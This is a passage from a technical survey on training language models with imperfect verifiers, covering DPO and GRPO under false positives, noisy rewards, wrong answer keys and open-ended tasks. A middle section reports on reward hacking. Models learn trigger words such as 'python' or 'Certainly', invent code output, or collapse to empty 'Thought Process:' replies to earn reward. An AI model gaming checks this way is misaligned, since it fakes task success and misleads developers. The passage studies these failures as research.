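G3PO always ranks a correct output above an incorrect one. In one example with six outputs, the process reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer. Ranking by that score alone would give the answer an advantage of +2, but G3PO gives it −0.4. On a set of medical reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy was 65.2% with G3PO and 62.7% with GRPO. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, the averages were 59.5% with G3PO and 57.7% with GRPO.

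Unlike ordinary pairs and GRPO, the ranking also provides a training signal when every output has the same verdict. This is useful when all the outputs are correct, but when all are wrong, the formula still gives +2 to the one the process reward model scores highest, so training makes a wrong answer more probable.

### How many of the chosen outputs are correct?

Pairs built from pass/fail verdicts can also reward wrong answers, because some chosen outputs are false positives. Their share depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on the verifier. Let $p$ be the model's success rate, $a$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. A fraction $p(1-b)$ of all outputs are correct and pass, and a fraction $(1-p)a$ are wrong and pass. By Bayes' rule, the share of passing outputs that are correct is

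$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

Suppose a model with a 5% success rate produces 50 correct outputs and 950 wrong ones. An answer matcher with 1% false positives and 14% false negatives accepts 43 of the correct outputs and, on average, 9.5 of the wrong ones, so about 82% of the chosen outputs are correct. A test suite with 15% false positives and no false negatives accepts all 50 correct programs and about 142 wrong ones, so only 26% of the chosen outputs are correct. The 14% matches the average that Huang and colleagues measured for one matcher, and the 15% is an assumed value for a weak test suite.

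The same calculation gives the share of each kind of pair, assuming errors occur at random and the developer draws pairs at random.

| Checker | Success rate | Correct over wrong | Wrong over wrong | Correct over correct | Wrong over correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 5% | 81.3% | 18.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Matcher | 50% | 86.6% | 1.0% | 12.2% | 0.1% |
| Matcher | 90% | 43.9% | 0.1% | 55.9% | 0.1% |
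| Test suite | 5% | 26.0% | 74.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Test suite | 50% | 87.0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Test suite | 90% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

With the weak test suite and a 5% success rate, nearly three-quarters of the pairs consist of two wrong programs. With the matcher and a 90% success rate, more than half consist of two correct answers. Pairs that rank a wrong response above a correct one are very rare, because the verifier would have to misjudge both.

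Both checkers produce fairly accurate labels when success rates are moderate. This could partly explain why Xiong and colleagues got the best results from problems of medium difficulty, though they attribute those results to how much the model can learn from such problems.

Skipping prompts without mixed verdicts doesn't remove these errors, and an error may be the only reason a prompt has mixed verdicts. Suppose a developer samples eight programs for a problem the model never solves. If the tests pass each wrong program independently 15% of the time, there is a 73% chance that at least one passes, and the problem enters the training data with a wrong program as the chosen output. In practice, a weak test suite's errors are systematic, so some problems would produce many such pairs and others none.

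Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in real programs. They had models of different strengths write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task, then ran those that passed the original tests against the EvalPlus suite. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well. By Bayes' rule, though, the same trend would appear even if every model's wrong programs passed equally often, because a weaker model writes fewer correct ones.

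Sampling more outputs per problem yields passes on harder problems, where a smaller share of passes are correct, though the share for any given problem stays the same. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes this point about repeated rounds of DPO on mathematics, arguing that solutions that pass only with a larger sampling budget are more likely to be false positives.

Guessing matters less when the model is already accurate. If a model reasoned soundly on 70% of four-option questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 77.5%, and 90% of its passing solutions would contain sound reasoning. Pang and colleagues' model started at 77.8% on ARC, which may be why lucky guesses did not stop it from reaching 86.7%.

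### What a model learns from two wrong answers

A pair of wrong answers can still be useful if the chosen one is less wrong. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model only on such pairs, mostly using GPT-4o to decide which answer was better. On a task of filling in missing facts, accuracy rose from 55.5% to at most 62.7% with pairs of the model's own wrong answers, compared with 80.5% when the chosen answers were correct. On finding the shortest path through a network, accuracy rose from 14.2% to 29.2% with the best set of wrong-only pairs, but only to 15.3% with correct-over-wrong pairs. Each test set had only about 60 questions, and these are the best of several variants, so the exact figures are unreliable.

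A wrong program that passes three tests is probably closer to correct than one that fails them, so the 74% of pairs in the example that rank one wrong program over another might still be useful. What the model learns from them depends on how the two programs differ.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed this with an artificial task in which the only goal was to write more bold headings. Their model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, although every training example had fewer headings than it normally wrote. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. In a more realistic test, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose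 by 0.4 points, and fell by 0.7 when they reversed the preference.

DPO can strengthen a consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers far beyond anything in the data. For example, if wrong programs that pass tend to drop duplicates and wrong programs that fail don't, the model may learn to drop duplicates. Pairs of two correct answers may be much less harmful. If the checker accepts "1/2" and rejects "one half", the model learns mainly to write fractions in digits.

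### Correcting for bad labels

Researchers have proposed many versions of DPO for unreliable labels, but most treat an error as a swap of the chosen and rejected outputs. If a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs is swapped at random, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the loss

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

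where $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss and $L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the labels reversed. Averaged over random swaps, the reversed terms cancel and leave the loss that correct labels would have given.

This is a poor fit for verifier errors. In the matcher example at a 5% success rate, 18% of the chosen outputs are wrong, but only about 0.1% of the pairs are swapped. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.18 would correct for swaps that never happened. Nearly all of the faulty pairs contain two wrong answers, so reversing them would not help.

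*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows for this case. The method compares the input to the sigmoid in the DPO loss with a running average over recent pairs. This input is positive when training has moved the model towards the chosen output relative to the rejected one. If it is unusually high, the method treats the label as correct, and if it is unusually low, the method partly reverses the label. The method takes values near the average as evidence of a tie and discourages a strong preference either way. Training begins with ordinary DPO because these values carry little information at first.

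To test this, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of their training pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, which suggests ties can do more damage than the bold-heading experiment implies. When 30% of the labels were swapped instead, a small model trained with PLC-DPO still won 61.9% of comparisons against a model trained with plain DPO on the unswapped data. That test used only 80 prompts, with a reward model as the judge.

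The method relies on the model's own preferences to decide which labels to doubt. When Cho and colleagues swapped 5% of the labels, the method gave reversal an average weight of about 27%. Some of the original labels were surely wrong too, but probably not that many. In mathematics and code, a program's verdict is often more reliable than the model's preference, so the method could reverse correct labels on the problems where the model has most to learn. Cho and colleagues tested it on general preference datasets, not on pairs labelled by a verifier.

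For verifier-labelled pairs, a low pass rate on a prompt is a simpler sign that the labels may be wrong. If a test suite accepts 15% of wrong programs, and 15% of the programs for a prompt pass, all the programs for that prompt may be wrong. Running a stricter check on the chosen outputs for such prompts would target the labels most likely to be wrong.

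## Random, systematic and exploitable errors: what each does to training

Two verifiers that make the same number of mistakes can affect the model they train very differently, depending on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the prompt or output. For example, a matcher that rejects every answer written in words makes systematic errors. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the model can learn to produce the feature that triggers it.

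### How much information a verdict carries

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. If errors are random, with false-positive rate $a$ and false-negative rate $b$, a wrong output earns an average reward of $a$ and a correct one $1-b$. One formula covers both cases:

$$E[r\mid c]=a+Jc,\qquad J=1-a-b$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant $a$ cancels and only $J$ separates the rewards of correct and wrong outputs. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. When $J$ is 0, correct and wrong outputs receive the same reward on average, so the verdict carries no information. When $J$ is negative, wrong outputs receive more reward on average and training reinforces them.

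The answer matcher in the earlier example has 1% false positives and 14% false negatives, and the test suite has 15% false positives and no false negatives, so both have a $J$ of 0.85. But on problems the model seldom solves, most of the outputs the matcher accepted were correct, while most of those the test suite accepted were wrong.

This difference matters in GRPO too, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by

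$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\quad q=a+Jp$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate and $q$ is the share of outputs that pass. At a success rate of 5%, this gap is 3.8 with the matcher and 2.2 with the test suite. At 95%, it is 2.2 with the matcher and 4.2 with the test suite. False positives therefore slow learning most on hard problems, and false negatives on easy ones.

Rad and colleagues then derive how the success rate on a single prompt changes over time. In the simplest case, with learning rate $\eta$,

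$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the model improves. As long as $J$ is above zero, the success rate approaches 100%, and random errors only delay this.

To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped test verdicts at random. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model scored about 12.8%.

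| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction where the formula predicts. But no noisy run caught up with the clean one in 1,410 steps, so the claim that they all end in the same place is still unconfirmed.

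The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 show that false positives harm training more here. The advantage gap can explain this, since at the starting accuracy it is about 1.6 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.7 for the one that makes only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to another of their results, about the last stage of training, but that result implies the opposite, that a verifier without false negatives will finish faster.

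The prediction also assumes there is no penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but many developers add one, as *Tulu 3* did. According to Rad and colleagues, the success rate then settles at a level that depends on $J$, so random errors lower the final result as well as delaying it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with such a penalty in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have occurred because the study didn't use clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update.

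### How many random flips a model can tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped the verdicts on all sampled solutions to a randomly chosen share of the problems. Without flips, accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With verdicts flipped on 40% of the problems ($J = 0.2$), accuracy still peaked at 72.02%, but at 50% ($J = 0$), training failed.

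This tolerance may be less remarkable than it sounds, because another of their experiments suggests that most of the gain never depended on correct verdicts. They rewarded the model for using 40 phrases such as "we know that", without checking its answers, and accuracy peaked at 70.21%. Correct verdicts therefore added only about 5.6 points to the peak, and flipping 40% of them removed 3.8 of those points. Accuracy soon fell under the phrase reward, because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

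Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the questions were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a similar test on code. Qwen3 8B was trained on 374 MBPP exercises and scored by the average share of tests it passed on 90 others. With clean rewards, it scored 89.0%. Reversing the verdicts for whole groups of programs lowered this score by less than one point at rates up to 20%, by about two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. The confidence interval for the 20% rate is wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, because there were so few exercises and runs.

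At a flip rate of 10%, flipping single programs lowered the final score more than flipping whole groups. The scores were 86.3% and 88.3% respectively, compared with 88.4% for clean training. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single outputs to have little effect. The result on code suggests that they chose the milder test, though only two runs used single-program flips.

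If a verifier wrongly passes one program in a group of eight wrong programs, that program receives an advantage of +2.65 and training makes it more probable. Wrongly passing all eight has no such effect, because the rewards stay equal and every advantage is still zero. In groups with mixed results, flipping every verdict reverses all the advantages, but correct verdicts on other groups outweigh this as long as fewer than half are flipped.

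Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's score peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, so that acceptance rate alone would not have distinguished them. The smaller judge accepted more incorrect programs, but the experiment used one run per judge and did not isolate the cause.

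### When the answer key is wrong

A random flip of the reward can favour a wrong answer on one occasion and a correct one on the next, whereas a wrong reference answer makes the verifier reject the correct solution every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), the wrong references came from mistakes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that was then trained on them.

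They started from the mislabelled dataset described earlier and removed the 16.4% of entries whose "wrong" answers had proved correct, which left 12,769 problems.

The model trained on this set scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. The average loss in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

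When a question's reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a share $a$ of the wrong ones, so $J = -a$ for that question. The average $J$ over a dataset can be well above zero even if the reward on some questions consistently favors wrong answers over correct ones.

The source of the wrong answers also matters. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong label affects training only if the model can produce an output that matches it. A model easily reproduces its own mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong references than on the correct ones.

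When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as references, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. By the reasoning above, random numbers should be much less harmful, because the model rarely matches them. The rare matches may be the cause, since a single match in a group of 16 outputs receives an advantage of +3.87, however poor its reasoning.

They also tested human errors. In a sample of 600 database questions from BIRD, a standard dataset, they corrected 372 reference queries. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original set gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set.

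### Why the two conclusions are compatible

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* study different errors, although their titles seem to contradict each other. In the first, Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, drawing new flips each time a question came up. At a flip rate of 20%, a question that comes up ten times gets about eight correct verdicts. If 20% of the reference answers are wrong instead, the overall error rate may be similar, but the model gets bad feedback on a fifth of the questions all ten times. More passes through the data therefore correct for random flips but reinforce the errors from wrong reference answers.

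The measured losses are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. At a 10% error rate, Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points, which is within the uncertainty of the results on code. With half the references wrong, all the training methods they tested scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points with 40% random flips. The models and tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but a developer with a few per cent of references wrong should probably expect only a small loss.

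Neither kind of error gives the model a general way to earn reward without doing the task.

### Errors the model learns to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied exploitable errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added one error at a time to this otherwise perfect verifier and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
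|---|---|
| Moderate rates of random flips | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain LaTeX bracket | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

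According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

An output that contains the trigger word always gets a reward of 1, while an ordinary attempt gets 1 only if it is correct. When the model is right 30% of the time, adding the word raises the average reward by 0.7, so training quickly makes the word more common. Once every output contains it, every reward is 1, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

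The two words led to different results because of what the model wrote along with them. "Certainly" became an opening word, followed by mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", the model learned to write code it could not run and then make up the output. Training had rewarded this habit, even though it kept the model from doing the arithmetic. For the sum above, the model gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

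The initial error rate does not predict how training will turn out. Accuracy can collapse even if very few outputs contain the trigger for a verifier error at first. Egashira and colleagues also found that one error pattern, asymmetric around the correct answer, caused a collapse, while a symmetric version with a strictly higher error rate only made improvement stop early.

Two quantities predict the damage better: how often the untrained model produces the trigger, and how much more reward those outputs receive than others. A trigger that worked only half the time did no lasting harm. If the trigger makes every answer wrong, those answers receive an average reward of 0.5, less than honest attempts receive once the model is right more than half the time.

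Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that an idealised form of GRPO raises the probability of earning the reward above its starting level. The proof doesn't depend on what the reward measures, so it also applies to reward earned through a trigger.

Models also exploit verifiers that nobody has tampered with. In Helff and colleagues' puzzles about trains, models learned to list labels instead of finding a rule. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a model judge in which 94.26% of the outputs became only "Thought Process:".

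Not every systematic false positive is exploitable in practice. Zhang found that the share of wrong programs that passed the leaky MBPP tests did not grow, even when training ran twice as long. A wrong program usually needs a different mistake to pass each exercise's tests, whereas a single word can produce a false positive on every prompt.

Once a model has found a trigger, it is hard to stop the model from producing it. Egashira and colleagues tried regularly switching to the perfect verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, switching every ten steps delayed the collapse, but preventing it took a switch every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

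### Why error rates change during training

A verifier's error rates depend on the outputs it receives, and training changes those outputs. Suppose a test suite rejects 90 of 100 wrong programs and accepts the other 10. The rejected kinds receive no reward, so they become rarer during training, but the accepted kinds do not become rarer. If 80 of the 90 disappear, the suite accepts 10 of the remaining 20 wrong programs. Its false-positive rate has risen from 10% to 50%, although the tests are the same and the model has not learned any new way to get wrong programs accepted.

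Exploitation makes the false-positive rate rise faster. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers close to the right one, the rate approached 100% by about step 50, because the model had learned to estimate the sum instead of calculating it.

False negatives can become rarer for the same reason, because a model avoids what the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected all correct answers in English, the model started answering in Chinese. This restores the reward, but few English-speaking users would want answers in Chinese.

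Checkers can also make more errors when judging stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that answer matchers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that accepted 32% of the wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones. That study compared different models rather than following one through training, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens during training.

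Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. This requires a more trustworthy check than the one used for the reward, but a few hundred outputs would probably be enough to reveal a large change.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, a simple formula removes the average effect of random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The first, called backward correction, replaces the reward $r$ with one whose average equals the true correctness $c$. For a reward of 0 or 1, this means using

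$$r'=\frac{r-a}{J}$$

With the matcher from the earlier example, an accepted output now gets a reward of about 1.16 and a rejected one about −0.01. Correct outputs pass 86% of the time, so their average reward is 1, while the average for wrong outputs is 0.

The correction becomes unstable when $J$ is small. If 40% of verdicts are flipped, an accepted output gets a reward of 3 and a rejected one gets −2. These rewards are still right on average, but each wrong verdict has five times the effect, so the model needs many more samples to learn reliably.

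The correction also has no effect if the developer applies it before GRPO's normalisation. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so subtracting $a$ from every reward and dividing by $J$ leaves the advantages unchanged. Gupta and Joshi note that the corrections therefore have to be applied after normalisation.

The second method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. The developer can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected outputs. In a test with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gupta and Joshi report that with real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule. Xu and colleagues gained about as much by having a small model recheck all the rejected answers.

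Neither formula can identify which verdicts are wrong. Zhu and Kang applied the forward correction with the true error rates for their dataset containing wrong references, and it still did no better than ordinary GRPO. Average rates help little there because $J$ is positive on the questions with correct references and negative on the others. A single correction for the whole dataset still pushes the model in the wrong direction on the questions with wrong references.

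Exploitable errors are harder to correct for because their rates keep changing as the model learns. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction on exploitable errors. Repairing the reference or closing the gap in the verifier takes more work but removes the error itself.

### Why random rewards sometimes seem to work

Shao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, even though $J$ is zero for such rewards and the model should learn nothing from them. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model.

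Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours outputs that were already probable, which for this model means reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

Another group suspects that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small for a model to learn from, and argues that strong models, including some outside the Qwen family, can improve under random rewards.

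Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The explanations may be partly compatible, since they address different observations. Contamination could explain why scores rise on an old test but not on a new one, and clipping could explain why a random reward changes the model in a consistent direction.

Whichever is right, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a verifier works. Zhu and Kang's comparison with a reward for any boxed answer is useful because it shows how much of a gain comes from formatting answers properly. On a recent test, a model trained with a good verifier should clearly outscore models trained with this reward or a random one.

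### From reinforcement learning to preference pairs

All these training experiments used online reinforcement learning, in which the model constantly produces new outputs, so applying their results to DPO requires a further inference. Most of the wider evidence comes from mathematics, and of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math may be contaminated, which makes some of the results harder to interpret.

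The role of $J$ carries over directly. Take one correct output and one wrong output for the same prompt. If errors are random and independent, the verifier passes only the correct one with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ and only the wrong one with probability $ab$. The difference is

$$(1-a)(1-b)-ab=1-a-b=J$$

so on average such pairs teach the right preference whenever $J$ is positive.

DPO on a fixed set of pairs may tolerate random errors less well, because every pass repeats the same mislabelled pairs and DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model favours the output labelled as worse. Random errors then act more like wrong reference answers, which cause the same error each time. Sampling and labelling new outputs every round would let some of the random errors average out, but it would not correct the errors from a wrong reference.

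Exploitable errors affect training more slowly with fixed pairs, because the model cannot try out new triggers until the next round. But the first round's outputs may already contain some triggers. Suppose a model is right half the time, 2% of its outputs contain the word "python", and the verifier accepts every output with that word. The word then appears in about 4% of the accepted outputs and none of the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues used bold headings to test how far DPO can amplify a consistent difference like this, and found that the effect can be large. In the next round, the model would use the word more often.

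Developers can look for such differences before training by listing the words and formats that are much more common among chosen outputs than among rejected ones, then reading some of the chosen outputs that contain them. In the example, the word "python" would stand out, and checking a few sums would show that the answers were wrong.

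## What makes a task checkable, and why open-ended tasks are not

A verifier can only have a false-positive rate if some outputs are wrong. Suppose someone asks for help naming a bakery, and a model suggests "The Daily Loaf", "Crumb" and "Rise and Shine". None of these is an error, though the owner may like one and dislike the others. Shi and colleagues used rules for most of their domains but not for requests like this. The argument against using rules here has four steps:

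1. A rule's label helps training only if what the rule computes separates better outputs from worse ones.
2. To do this, the rule needs a property that is fixed in advance, that competent judges accept as settling whether an output succeeds, and that a program can compute.
3. For creative writing and open conversation, nobody knows of such a property.
4. So a rule for these tasks either carries no information about quality or rewards a stand-in, which training then pulls away from quality.

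A correctness criterion is a property, fixed before anyone sees the output, that determines whether the output succeeds. A task is open-ended if nobody knows such a criterion that covers what people want from the output. The argument is mostly sound, but step 2 sets a stricter requirement than step 1 does, and step 4 leaves out rules that do little more than reject plainly bad outputs.

### When accepted outputs are better on average

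Developers often train with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, give the ideal result of such training. The probability of an output $y$ becomes proportional to

$$q(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

where $q(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $t$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Let $u$ be the quality of an output, however people judge it for the task. If a rule gives a reward of 1 or 0, differentiating the average quality gives

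$$\frac{d}{dt}E[u]=s(1-s)\,(\bar u_{\text{pass}}-\bar u_{\text{fail}})$$

where $s$ is the share of outputs that pass, and the two barred terms are the average quality of accepted and rejected outputs. Training on the rule therefore raises quality whenever the accepted outputs are better on average. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, this is the same as saying that $J$ is positive.

A rule can meet this condition without determining whether a response is good. Suppose a model's consoling replies average 6 out of 10 when they have at least 20 words, and 3 when they are shorter, because many of the short ones break off mid-sentence. A minimum length would improve the replies, although having 20 words doesn't make a reply consoling. Even answer matching in mathematics is only a partial check, since it ignores the reasoning. Step 2 therefore requires more than a label needs to be of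 some help.

An agreed criterion matters more as training goes on. In the ideal formula, accepted outputs keep the same proportions among themselves, so their average quality never falls. But real models learn general habits, such as writing shorter answers, and a bad habit can spread if its outputs reliably pass the verifier. The quality of passing outputs can then fall if the verifier checks a property that only tends to go with quality, but not if that property defines success, because any output that has it is then good by definition.

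### Three meanings of "open-ended"

People call a task open-ended when it has many valid answers, when they disagree about which answers are good, or when the best answer depends on who is asking. A rule can check answers even when many are valid. For example, colouring a graph with three colours means giving each point a colour so that no two connected points match. A large graph can have millions of solutions, but a program can check any of them by looking at each connection once.

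It also needs no stored answer. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates problems like this, which include everything needed to check a solution, from competition mathematics, where the checker needs an answer that the solver doesn't have. The difference affects how much work a dataset takes to build, but a rule can label the outputs in both cases.

Disagreement about what makes an answer good is easy to confuse with dependence on who is asking. Two booksellers may recommend different novels because they have different ideas of what makes a novel good, or because they imagine different readers. Describing the same reader to both would help show which is the cause. If they then agree, the task only lacked information that the user could have put in the prompt. If they still disagree, more detail about the user will not produce a criterion.

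The cases below show that these difficulties can occur separately.

| Task | Many valid answers? | Do competent judges agree on what would settle success? | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Say what someone ate on a day nobody recorded | No | Yes | No, the evidence is gone |
| Prove a theorem in ordinary prose | Yes | Largely | Only after a faithful translation into a language such as Lean |
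| Summarise a report | Yes | On accuracy more than on what to include | In part |
| Write a joke | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Console a friend | Yes | On some visible behaviour | No, success depends on how the friend feels |

The question of what someone ate at an unrecorded meal has exactly one right answer, and nobody disputes what would make an answer right, but no rule can label the answers. Mittal and colleagues call a task verifiable when its correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria for judging it are subjective. The meal question fits neither definition well, because its criteria are not subjective but there is no record to measure an answer against.

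Mathematicians agreed fairly well on what counted as a prose proof for centuries before proof-checking programs such as Lean existed, so a task can become checkable without any change in what people want from it. A better tool would help less with a summary. It could test whether every claim in the summary appears in the original report, but a lawyer and an engineer may need different claims from that report.

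The consoling reply is also hard to check because a verifier has access to its text but not to whether the friend felt better. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a blog post on economics, gives a similar example from insurance. People can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish only whether it rained.

### How much of real use is open-ended?

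In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4. It classified 26,070 of them, or 70%, as having more than one valid answer.

This figure counts requests with many valid answers, but some of those requests still have a criterion for correctness. About 24% of the 26,070 asked for an explanation of a concept, and an explanation can be wrong. Requests for creative content made up 58%. That is about 40% of the whole sample, which is probably a closer estimate of the share that rules cannot judge. The sample also left out anything over 200 characters, which would exclude most requests with pasted code.

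*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites a broader figure from an OpenAI study, in which writing accounts for about 25% of ChatGPT use and about 40% of work-related messages. Writing also doesn't match the category of tasks without a full criterion exactly, since a letter to a tax office may have several requirements that a program could check. Still, by any of these figures, tasks without a full criterion are a large part of what people use language models for.

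### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions, which the table applies to two tasks.

| Wei's condition | A sum with a stored answer | A short story |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Yes | Mainly when quality differs greatly |
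| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, someone has to read it |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Only with many readers |
| The verdict closely follows quality | Yes, if the stored answer is right | It varies between readers |
| Solutions can be ranked by quality | No, they only pass or fail | Yes, roughly |

The conditions that people agree on what counts as success and that verdicts reflect quality are close to what a correctness criterion requires. The speed and scale conditions concern the time and effort that checking takes. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a moment, but testing it would take years. People could agree beforehand on a measure of success, such as lower blood pressure, so the diet has a criterion and fails only the speed condition.

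Developers can often reduce the work of checking solutions. Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of test cases, prepared in advance, makes later checks quick. This works because developers can use one stored answer or test to judge any number of solutions. Storing one good story would not help much in judging others, because another good story may have nothing in common with it.

The ability to rank solutions is the only condition that the story meets better than the sum. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks lack this ability and suggests averaging pass/fail results over many examples. Training evidently does not require it, since pass/fail verdicts are enough for DPO and GRPO.

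As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most popular benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four conditions would have trouble becoming popular. This weakens the evidence, because if models had improved just as fast at tasks that are hard to verify, popular benchmarks would not have shown it. The strongest version of the law, that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify", is also hard to refute, because a task that AI fails to solve might be impossible.

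Rules give developers cheap labels for some skills, and models will probably improve fastest at those skills unless the gains carry over to others. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the gains from mathematics training carried over to chat only a little.

### How far readers agree

Readers' opinions of stories are at least partly predictable, which they must be for any verifier to learn to judge stories. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), 18 trained annotators compared stories by human experts with stories by language models and chose the human story as more creative in 88 of 100 pairs.

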